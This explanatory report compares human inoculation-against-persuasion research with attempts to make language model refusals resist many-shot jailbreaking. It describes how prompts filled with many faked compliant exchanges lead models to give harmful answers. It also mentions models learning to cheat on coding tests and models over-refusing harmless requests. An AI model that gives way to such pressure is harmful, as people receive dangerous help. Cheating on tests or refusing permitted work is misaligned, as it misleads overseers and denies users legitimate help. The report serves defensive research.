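# Whether inoculation against persuasion makes model refusals robust to many-shot pressure

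## What are inoculation, refusal training and many-shot pressure?

In social psychology, inoculation means building resistance to persuasion by exposing someone in advance to a weakened attack on a belief, usually with a warning and a refutation. The idea dates from 1961 and takes its name from medicine. Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline requests for harmful help. Many-shot pressure works against that training by filling a single prompt with dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, then adding one more request.

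Developers cannot train a model on every attack it will meet. Hearing a weakened argument can help a person resist stronger ones. If practice at refusing short or mild attacks did the same for a model, a modest amount of training would protect it against many other attacks. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, because the human research is a useful guide only to the extent that refusal training resembles inoculation in people.

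### How a chat model comes to refuse

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge body of writing. This process doesn't treat harmful requests differently from other text, so developers train the model to refuse them afterwards, mostly in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts, attach the answer they want to each, and train the model to imitate those answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

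$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the wanted answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token of that answer. Lowering the sum makes the wanted answer more probable. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ mixes ordinary instructions with harmful prompts whose wanted answer is a refusal. The paper cites earlier experiments in which refusals making up about 5% of the data were often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

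In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it outright, which worked poorly when the user's intent was unclear. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 on safety ($s$) and on helpfulness ($h$) and multiplied the two to get the reward, $r = h \cdot s$. Dangerous help gets a reward of zero, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is low, and training favours refusals that give a brief reason and point to a safer alternative. This matters for the comparison with people because a refusal with a reason looks more like a rebuttal than a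 bare apology does.

"Refusal training" therefore covers several procedures that change the model in different ways, so a result about one may not apply to another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three of them on three open models: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and training on preferences between answers. The reasoning-based method consistently produced a distinct internal computation of refusal. No method managed to avoid dependence on a few fragile components, preserve general ability, and allow refusals to be corrected by small edits at the same time.

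### Many examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a year later some held a million or more. Longer windows made more room for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Each example in the prompt is called a shot.

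Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples (shots) performed much better than prompts with a few, across many kinds of task. They also found that many examples, unlike a few, could override biases the model had acquired in pretraining. This is useful for adapting a model to an unusual task, but less desirable if the examples override the model's tendency to refuse.

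*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that many examples of compliance in a prompt can also overcome refusals. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers after five such examples, or "shots", but gave them consistently after 256. In a test built from yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 shots were enough to produce the harmful behavior in every model tested, across four developers. The effect grows with the number of shots according to a power law, as does harmless in-context learning. This makes the problem hard to fix, because if the same mechanism lets a model learn both translation and compliance from examples, weakening one ability may weaken the other.

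The chat format also contributes to many-shot pressure. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that almost all chat models read a prompt as a series of turns labelled system, user or assistant. In post-training, the assistant's turns usually show it following instructions while keeping to its limits. A many-shot prompt repeatedly shows the assistant breaking those limits, and the model continues that pattern.

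These models are old by now, and newer experiments still don't test the most advanced ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested its defence on systems such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The shot counts in all of this work apply to the particular models tested and don't give a general threshold.

### The medical analogy

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, started from the observation that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs. A belief that nobody challenges is like a person raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but is vulnerable to a first infection. McGuire therefore worked with truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone had thought about how to defend them, such as the belief that everyone should see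 a doctor at least once a year.

McGuire's refutational defence was a message of about 600 words. It opened with the claim that the belief was obviously true but was sometimes the target of misguided attacks, then named two of the counterarguments and rebutted each in detail. One version defended yearly medical check-ups against the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Some participants later read a strong attack built on the same two objections, while others read one built on new objections, such as the claim that routine check-ups promote hypochondria. McGuire compared the two conditions to see whether inoculation also built resistance to arguments it had never mentioned, an effect now called umbrella protection.

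*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), a replication of the first inoculation experiment, describes the treatment as having two parts. The first is threat, the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which motivates the person to defend it. An explicit forewarning can produce threat, and so can the mere presence of an unexpected counterargument. The second part is refutational preemption, which gives the person material for that defence by stating opposing arguments and rebutting them before the person meets them in full.

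Researchers have also studied forewarning separately. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that persuasion experimenters typically don't tell participants an appeal is coming, partly because they expect a warning to weaken it. Health campaigns rely on the same assumption when they prepare adolescents to "say no" to pressure from friends. Warning people and giving them a rebuttal are separate treatments, and the distinction carries over to models, where a developer can put a caution in the prompt, train the weights, or do both.

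### Where the comparison might hold

The table sets out the correspondence that would let the human findings say something about language models.

| In people | Proposed counterpart in a model | What the match takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened argument | Short or mild attack | Short and long attacks differ only in strength |
| Refutation | Trained refusal, or a refusal with a stated reason | Practising the right response does the work of a rebuttal |
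| Forewarning | Warning text in the prompt | The warning keeps its effect as the prompt grows |
| Umbrella protection | Transfer to unseen attacks | Attacks have something in common that training can pick up |
| Repeated persuasion | More shots | Examples accumulate as repeated appeals do |

Every row in the table is a hypothesis, and the match between refutation and refusal looks especially doubtful. McGuire's attacks contained arguments, which his defences rebutted. A many-shot prompt usually contains examples of compliance, with no argument to rebut. A model that has practised refusing after eight such examples has learned to respond to a pattern without seeing an argument refuted. That practice might generalise well or badly.

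McGuire's proposed mechanism does not transfer easily to models either. In his account, a weakened attack shakes a person's complacency, and the person then looks for support for the belief. Fine-tuning does not need this step because it directly raises the probability of refusal. If a model trained on short attacks also resists long ones, there is probably a different explanation.

A person who is warned of an attack may have time to prepare, whereas a warning in a prompt shares the context window with the attack. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives some reason for caution about such warnings. Safety instructions in the system prompt held up well against several known attacks when the context was short, but as the context grew, the instructed model did worse than one with no instructions. The attacks were single requests at varying context lengths, so the finding is only indirect evidence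 about many-shot pressure.

The classic experiments did not test anything like a hundred examples in a row. McGuire's participants read one attacking message on a given belief, and Fransen and colleagues used one essay per belief, two to seven days after the treatment. *Constitutional adapters* also cites earlier findings that a long harmless context can erode safety behaviour on its own, so when a refusal fails at 200 shots, some of the failure may come from the length of the prompt.

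### Two other uses of the word

AI researchers also speak of inoculation and immunization in connection with two techniques that address different problems.

Inoculation prompting means requesting a bad trait during training so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model ordinarily picked up both habits. When the researchers added a training instruction to always speak Spanish, and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to stop models from learning to cheat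 on coding tests, but in some cases it also made them more likely to comply with harmful prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study of two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, found that some prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back, particularly those that put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training.

Immunization is meant to protect a model's weights from later retraining for harmful ends. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets four conditions for it. The model must resist harmful retraining, keep its ordinary abilities, resist even when the attacker uses data the defender never saw, and, ideally, remain trainable for harmless purposes. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four immunization methods,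 mostly on image models, and found that protection weakened substantially when the retraining differed from what the defenders had simulated.

Inoculation prompting controls what a model learns from its training data, and immunization concerns changes to the weights, which many-shot pressure does not alter. Neither technique tests resistance to pressure in a prompt.

### What a positive answer requires

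Training on weak attacks counts as inoculation against many-shot pressure only if the model still refuses harmful requests when the attacks are longer than those in its training data, still refuses them when the attacks are unfamiliar, and still answers harmless requests.

Testing a model on longer prompts shows whether it resists an attack or only gives way later. The immunization framework makes a similar distinction for harmful retraining, which never succeeds under "strong" resistance and only takes more effort under "weak" resistance. A model that used to give way at 50 shots and now gives way at 200 is safer where the context window is short, but an attacker with a longer window can still succeed. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested on attacks of up to thirty, since resistance at ten shots alone would have been weak evidence of resistance to longer attacks.

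Unfamiliar attacks matter because a defender rarely has the attacker's materials. An attack can be unfamiliar in topic, format or approach, and a defense that works on a new topic may not work against a new approach. Ackerman and Panickssery used two collections of harmful questions only for evaluation, not training. These questions are a counterpart to McGuire's novel counterarguments.

Without a check on harmless requests, the other results can mislead badly. As a comparison, *$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* (2026) fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, with about 700 examples for each of five categories of harm. The models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but they also refused 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and category. Developers now tend to report both measures. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to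 harmful requests and low rates of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Separate filters have the same problem, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses.

A model could resist many-shot pressure by no longer learning from examples at all, but it would then also do badly at the translation task and similar tasks. Ordinary over-refusal tests can miss this problem. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore checked whether their trained model could still work out a rule about strings of ones and zeros from examples alone, with no instructions in the prompt.

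## How strongly does inoculation protect people's attitudes, and for how long?

Inoculated people usually still change their minds when they meet a strong attack on their view, but less than people who had no preparation. The protection is small to moderate and weakens over weeks.

### The founding experiments

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. Vinson (1978) reviews it and later work in *Resistance to Persuasion*. The beliefs in the experiment were health truisms, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal or that mental illness is not contagious. When McGuire and Papageorgis tried out such beliefs on students, more than three quarters marked the very top of a 15-point scale.

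The students thought they were taking a test of verbal and analytical skill. In one session they worked through a defence of a truism. Some defences were refutational, and others, called supportive, gave only reasons for believing the truism. Two days later the students read a strong attack on the truism and then rated how much they believed the truism. They also read attacks on truisms they had not practised defending, which showed how much an attack weakened belief without a prior defence.

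In a companion experiment with 168 students, McGuire presented the defence and the attack in a single two-hour session. The table gives the mean belief under each treatment in both experiments.

| Treatment | Attack two days after defence | Attack in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 12.62 | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 6.64 | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 | 10.54 |
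| Refutation, then attack with the same objections | about 10.3 | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new objections | not tested | 9.96 |

In the two-day experiment, the attack alone lowered belief by six points. Refutation prevented about 60% of that loss, while support prevented about an eighth, too little to distinguish from no defence. Students' belief also stayed higher after the attack when they read a finished rebuttal (about 11.3) than when they had to write their own (about 9.3), so the quality of the material mattered as well as the effort.

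Before any attack, the supportive defence had looked better. Students who had just worked through it rated their belief at about 14.3, against 13.9 for those who had worked through a refutation. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. He argued that people who have never heard a truism questioned find arguments for it too obvious to bother with, and that an objection gives them a reason to take the rebuttal seriously.

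If that is right, supportive arguments should become useful once something has shaken a person's confidence. McGuire tested this by combining the two defences. After new objections, belief was 9.96 with refutation alone and 11.25 with refutation and support together. McGuire also predicted that support would help more if it came after the refutation, but the order made almost no difference.

The advantage of refutation depends on the belief being unquestioned. Vinson describes a 1978 experiment in which Pryor and Steinfatt compared defences of beliefs held with different degrees of conviction. For the most strongly held beliefs, supportive and refutational defences both gave complete resistance. Pryor suspected that these beliefs were no longer truisms and that students had already heard arguments on both sides, so they did not need an objection to alert them that the belief could be challenged.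 Vinson's own check is consistent with this, since students marked the top of the scale for toothbrushing on only 20 of 80 questionnaires. For beliefs about which people were roughly neutral, support failed, but refuting the objections used in the attack still worked a week later.

### The size of the effect

McGuire's early papers reported too little statistical detail to calculate a reliable effect size. Fransen and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities and registered their analysis in advance. They used one of the original truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a newer one about the importance of investing in education. Each student received the same kind of treatment on both topics, whereas in the 1961 experiment one student could receive several kinds, which might have influenced one another.

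After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss, compared with about 60% in the original study. The result was clearer for education than for antibiotics. On antibiotics, inoculated students lost 1.06 points and those who had read nothing lost 1.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The antibiotics messages were sixty years old, and Fransen and colleagues suggest that readers may have found them outdated.

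Comparing how far attitudes fell also makes the benefit look slightly larger than it was. Inoculated students began a little lower than untreated ones (12.91 against 13.13), perhaps because they had just read objections to the belief. After the attack, they scored 11.51 and the untreated students 10.91, a gap of 0.6 on a 15-point scale. That gap matters as well as the change, because it shows where people ended up.

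Other researchers had meanwhile run many experiments of their own. Banas and Rains combined 54 cases in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results, and found that inoculation beat both supportive messages and no treatment. Fransen and colleagues give the average effects as $f = 0.11$ against supportive messages (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16) and $f = 0.21$ against no treatment (0.19 to 0.24). With two groups of equal size, $f$ is half the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations:

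$$f = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{|M_1 - M_2|}{\sigma}$$

Inoculated people were about 0.4 standard deviations more resistant than untreated people, and about 0.2 more than people who had read supportive messages. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person resists more than roughly two thirds of untreated people. That is a useful effect for a short reading task, but many inoculated people will still be easier to persuade than many untreated people.

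The pooled figures leave out McGuire's own experiments, again because of the missing statistics. Only about half of the included studies compared inoculation with support, the comparison McGuire cared about most, so that comparison rests on less evidence than the one with no treatment.

### Objections and topics the inoculation left out

The single-session experiment showed no umbrella protection. Students who read a refutation and then faced new objections ended at 9.96, and students with no defence ended at 9.94. Taken alone, this result would suggest that inoculation only protects people against objections they have already seen answered.

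Experiments with a longer gap gave a different result. In one that Vinson describes, the attack came a week after the defence. Without a defence, the attack reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Belief fell only to 8.70 among students who had read a refutation of objections other than those in the attack, which was not significantly worse than among students who had read a refutation of the same objections. Students also rated the attack's credibility out of 70. The average was 53.69 with no defence and 45.20 after a refutation of the same objections, and refuting different objections lowered it by nearly as much. Reading a refutation of some objections apparently made people more doubtful about others.

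McGuire explained the delay by proposing that a person whose confidence has been shaken looks for further arguments, which takes time. In a later experiment that compared several intervals, protection against new objections was stronger two days after the defence than immediately after it, as he had predicted. Protection against the same objections the defence had addressed had barely changed after two days but had dropped significantly by the end of a week.

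Across the studies they pooled, Banas and Rains found that refuting objections different from those in the later attack protected people as well as refuting the same ones. But they found no rise in resistance during the first days, since people resisted immediate attacks about as well as attacks that came after a moderate delay. Umbrella protection therefore has good support, while the idea that it needs time to develop rests mainly on McGuire's own experiments.

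Inoculation can sometimes protect attitudes on topics the treatment did not cover. In *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), inoculated participants changed their attitudes less than a control group on two of three such topics. They also reported more threat and produced more counterarguments on those topics, and counterarguing seemed to account for most of the effect. Because the third topic showed no such benefit, protection across topics is less dependable than protection against new objections to the same belief.

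Some researchers aim for broad protection by teaching people to recognise misleading techniques, such as the use of fake experts, instead of rebutting particular claims. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker reported in 2017 that this approach worked in experiments on climate misinformation. FORRT's *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Schmid-Petri and Bürger in 2021, which failed. Researchers also dispute whether teaching techniques makes people better judges or merely more suspicious.

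These results encourage the idea that practice against some attacks could protect against others, but none of the experiments changed the kind of pressure, for example by rebutting arguments and then showing participants a long series of other people giving in. A new objection in McGuire's experiments was still a written argument of about the same length, on the same belief, in the same format.

### Warnings without a rebuttal

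Forewarning people takes less work than inoculating them because nobody has to write a rebuttal. In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis tested how much a warning adds to a defence. According to Vinson, students who were warned before defending a truism scored 11.67 after the attack, compared with 10.93 for students who weren't warned. The warning helped only students with supportive defences, not those with refutational defences, who had already seen objections to the belief.

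This experiment combined a warning with material for a defence. Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses of the effect of a warning alone, separating attitudes measured before the message from those measured after it. After hearing the message, people who had been warned were generally less persuaded than people who had not, as experimenters had long assumed.

Before the message arrived, however, people who had been warned tended to shift towards the position they were about to hear. A likely reason is that people don't want to look gullible. Someone who expects to be persuaded can move part of the way first, so that the later change seems smaller or more like their own idea. The shift is more likely on topics that matter little to the person. On a topic they care about, a warning gives them a reason to collect arguments for the view they already hold.

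A warning is therefore less reliable than a rebuttal. It can motivate people to defend their view, but its effect depends on whether they have arguments to use and want to keep that view. The result also depends on when attitudes are measured, since people given the same warning can appear to concede before the message and resist after it.

### More than one attack

The nearest human parallel to many-shot pressure is a series of attacks on one attitude, which few researchers have studied. Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, pointed out that earlier inoculation studies had varied the content and timing of attacks but never the number, and their own experiment used two attacks.

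The researchers recruited 433 business students and kept those with a favourable view of cars or television sets made in Japan or the United States. One group read an inoculation message, which opened with a threat to that view, then raised criticisms and rebutted them. Another group read a supportive message. About two weeks later, everybody read an attack on the product's reputation. A restoration group, which had read nothing before the attack, received a rebuttal straight after it. A control group received no help. After two more weeks, everybody read either the same attack again or a different one.

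After both attacks, inoculated students rated the product's country of origin at 5.37 on a 7-point scale. The supportive and restoration groups both rated it 4.81, and the control group rated it 3.38. The control group had only 43 members in this analysis, but the two-point gap between it and the inoculated group is large. Inoculated students resisted the later attack equally well whether it repeated the earlier one or used new content, which is further evidence of umbrella protection.

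The inoculated students' resistance weakened between the attacks. Their average rating was 5.73 after one attack and 5.46 after two, and the average number of arguments they could recognise as their own fell from 15.97 to 14.40. Both declines were small but statistically significant. Their opinion of the attacking message hardly changed.

Ivanov and colleagues could not tell whether resistance declined because the additional attack weakened it or because the inoculation faded during the two weeks before that attack. The experiment had no group of students who skipped the earlier attack and read only the later one, which was needed to separate these explanations. The earlier attack may even have helped by keeping people alert, in which case resistance would have dropped further without it. Ivanov and colleagues recommended experiments with more attacks to find out whether any number of them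 would eliminate the protection, and if so, how many.

A comparison with language models needs that number. Two measurements show that resistance fell, but not whether it would level off, keep falling at the same rate or drop sharply after a tenth attack. A test that stopped so early would also have missed any effect of many-shot pressure on Claude 2.0, which still refused after five examples.

The timing also differs. Students had two weeks between attacks to forget, talk to friends or think of replies, whereas a model receives all the examples in one prompt. Closely spaced attacks could be harder for people to resist because they leave no time for recovery, or easier because the rebuttal is still fresh. The experiment by Ivanov and colleagues gives no evidence either way.

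### Decay and boosters

Resistance fades because people forget and lose interest in defending a belief that nobody is attacking. Banas and Rains found that it held up over short and moderate delays, then began to decay after about two weeks. McGuire's experiments suggest that some defences fade faster, with supportive ones losing whatever small effect they had within days.

More recent work has followed people for longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade sooner. These participants learned to resist misinformation, whereas McGuire's students defended a particular truism, so the durations are not directly comparable.

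The medical analogy suggests an obvious remedy, which is to repeat the dose. Early results with boosters were disappointing. Ivanov and colleagues review several attempts:

- In a 1966 experiment by Tannenbaum, Macauley and Norris, boosters increased resistance, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.
- McGuire found in 1961 that a booster helped people counterargue only when inoculation, booster and attack all dealt with the same content.
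- Pfau and colleagues reported in 2004 that reinforcement kept people producing counterarguments for longer without making them more resistant.

One possible explanation is that researchers gave the boosters before any attack, when people may still have doubted that one was coming. Ivanov and colleagues had hoped that a real attack would work as a better booster, because it would show people how serious the threat was. Their inoculated students showed slightly weaker resistance after the second attack, so the experiment did not directly support this idea.

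Maertens and colleagues found that boosters designed to strengthen people's memory of the inoculation slowed the decay of its effect. Earlier boosters may have failed partly because of what they refreshed, since a message that renews a person's sense of danger doesn't necessarily help them recall what was wrong with the argument.

This kind of decay has no direct counterpart in a fine-tuned model. The model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a refusal learned in training doesn't fade over time, but the content of a prompt can weaken it. The human results on repeated attacks are therefore much more relevant to many-shot pressure than the results on delay, though they are also far fewer.

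### Threat, counterarguing and memory

McGuire's theory gives threat the main role, and some early evidence fits. Vinson reports an experiment in which defences that raised more threat produced significantly more resistance. The 1962 forewarning result also fits, because the warning helped only the students whose defence contained no threat of its own.

The later evidence is weaker. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat or greater involvement in the topic. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether inoculation could protect people's commitment to their New Year's resolutions. The messages produced the usual feeling of threat, but people who read them were no more resistant in their attitudes, their confidence or their intention to keep the resolution. Feeling threatened is evidently not enough to produce resistance. It could still be necessary, if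 most inoculation messages create enough threat to motivate people to defend their views and any extra makes no difference.

Counterarguing has somewhat better support. In the experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, inoculated students recognised an average of 14.23 arguments after two attacks, compared with 9.77 in the supportive group and 8.07 in the control group. In *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation*, counterarguing also seemed to explain why protection spread to other topics.

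But people argue back silently, so researchers have to measure this indirectly. Ivanov and colleagues gave students a list of arguments and asked which ones they had thought of, which may prompt people to tick replies they never made. A more serious problem is that some boosters prolonged counterarguing without increasing resistance. If arguing back were the main cause of resistance, more of it should have produced more resistance. In McGuire's early work, too, inoculated students wrote only slightly more arguments of their own than other students, and the difference could have been due to chance.

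Memory explains some results that the other two accounts don't. Refuting the exact objections in an attack works immediately, before people have had time to prepare anything, and becomes less effective as they forget the details. The success of memory boosters also supports this explanation. But remembering a rebuttal doesn't by itself explain how people resist an objection they have never heard. They might remember a more general lesson, such as that attacks on this belief tend to be weak, and the lower credibility ratings in the one-week experiment are consistent with that.

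Maertens and colleagues propose that motivation leads people to learn and use the inoculation, and that memory determines how long its effect lasts. This fits the evidence better than an explanation based on threat alone. On this account, the effect in humans depends on a person wanting to keep a belief, recalling a reason for it and applying that reason to a new argument. Fine-tuning requires none of these.

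## Does inoculation make people more discerning or only more suspicious?

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. It usually lowers people's trust in false headlines, but in several experiments it also lowered their trust in true ones. This problem could not arise in McGuire's experiments, because each participant had to defend a sound belief against a misleading attack. Newer games and videos prepare people for a mixture of true and false material, and if researchers count only the false items, someone who rejects everything will look well protected.

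### Two ways to reject more false headlines

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford traces signal detection theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. The theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell good items from bad, from response bias, a general tendency to call items bad.

Suppose two groups each judge 100 false headlines and 100 true ones. Before training, both reject 70 of the false headlines and 30 of the true ones. Each group then takes a different training course. Afterwards, both reject 80 of the false headlines, but group A rejects only 20 of the true ones, while group B rejects 42.

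The hit rate $H$ is the share of false headlines that a group rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of true headlines that it rejects. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of discrimination, $d'$, and a measure of bias, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means people lean towards rejection.

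| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before training | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 | 140 |
| Group A after training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |
| Group B after training | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.32 | 138 |

Group A learned to tell true headlines from false ones, while Group B only became more likely to reject headlines and made slightly more mistakes than before. Both groups would have scored the same if all the headlines had been false.

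Group B's habit would do more damage outside the experiment because, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, most people see far more true news than false. In a feed of 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, group B would catch five more false headlines than before and wrongly reject 114 more true ones.

In most experiments, participants give a rating, often from 1 to 7, instead of a yes or no. Researchers can treat each point on the scale as a cut-off, calculate both rates there, and plot the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures how well people rank true items above false ones, whatever cut-off they would use. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination.

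### The case for suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to existing data on two online games. In Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes playing a producer of fake news who tries to gain followers without losing credibility, and learns six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about Covid-19. Earlier papers had concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation, but one of them did not report the ratings of true items, and another left them out of its main analysis.

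The reanalysis covered five papers, which included eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups that played Tetris or no game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared each group's ratings before and after, and expressed the changes in standard deviations.

| Change from before to after | Inoculation game | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 ($p = 0.606$) |
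| Bias towards calling items false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 ($p = 0.012$) |

The players became more suspicious than the controls, with no clear advantage in discrimination. The largest dataset, with 13,564 players, did show a small gain in discrimination, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this gain to the choice of headlines. The true ones came from major news events, whereas the original researchers had invented the false ones. Players were already sure about the true headlines, so a general rise in suspicion would mostly have affected the false ones.

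These figures are stronger evidence that the games increased suspicion than that they failed to improve discrimination. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the difference in discrimination, so a modest benefit remains possible.

New experiments also found more suspicion. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* (Graham and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students repeated an earlier test of Bad News with a larger number of true tweets. In all four replications, the game lowered belief in true and false tweets by the same or almost the same amount. Graham and colleagues caution that players may just have become more sparing with high ratings, without changing their minds about the tweets.

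A large experiment by Iyengar and colleagues had found the opposite. They reported in 2023 that 1,002 Indian participants rated headlines more accurately after playing the game Bad News, and the ROC analysis of their data showed a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but they recruited online rather than through universities, so their participants may have differed from Iyengar's in other ways.

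### The reply from inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both inoculation games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general.

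The two reanalyses used different data and different methods, so comparing them doesn't show which difference led to their different answers. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham studied only two games, calculated an area and a bias score for each participant, and averaged the effects across groups. Simchon and colleagues added videos and many more experiments, and fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the individual experiments and the overall pattern together so that noisy results count for less.

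The main concern with the larger analysis is that, as Stafford notes, all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. Including more experiments should make the average more precise, but it would not remove any flaw they shared, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs. The earlier reanalysis has the same limitation, because its data came from the same group. Experiments by other teams are therefore especially valuable, and the ones described here mostly favour the sceptics. Stafford points to independent work by Hoes and colleagues in 2024, which found more scepticism and no better discrimination.

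*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader set of 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered participants' credibility ratings of false items by 0.36 standard deviations, raised their ratings of true items by 0.20, and widened the gap between the two by 0.20. About half of the studies of false items came from outside the group that promotes inoculation, and their results were similar.

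This looks like the independent support Stafford wanted, but the estimate for the gap rests on 12 studies from five papers, at least four of which came from that same group. Also, when Lu and colleagues adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect on false items shrank from 0.36 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for the gap needed no such adjustment.

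Lu and colleagues' measure was the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that this difference still mixes discrimination with bias. The journal published a critique in 2025, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. It also published a correction to the meta-analysis, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

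None of this bears directly on McGuire's findings or on the average effects that Banas and Rains calculated, which concern resistance to attacks on a particular attitude. In their systematic review, *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation*, Loughnan and colleagues (2026) describe research on games and videos as applying several recent extensions of inoculation theory in novel ways, and these extensions could fail even if the original theory is right.

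The result may also depend on what people practise. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to the games. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 participants, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among people who only played Bad News and by 0.16 among those who also did the exercises. The exercises improved discrimination only slightly (by 0.06), so their clearer benefit was to limit the rise in suspicion.

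### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

Inoculation games and videos usually teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. This helps people judge what is true only if false items use those techniques more often than true ones do, and if people remember that the techniques are an imperfect sign of falsehood, since a frightening headline can be accurate.

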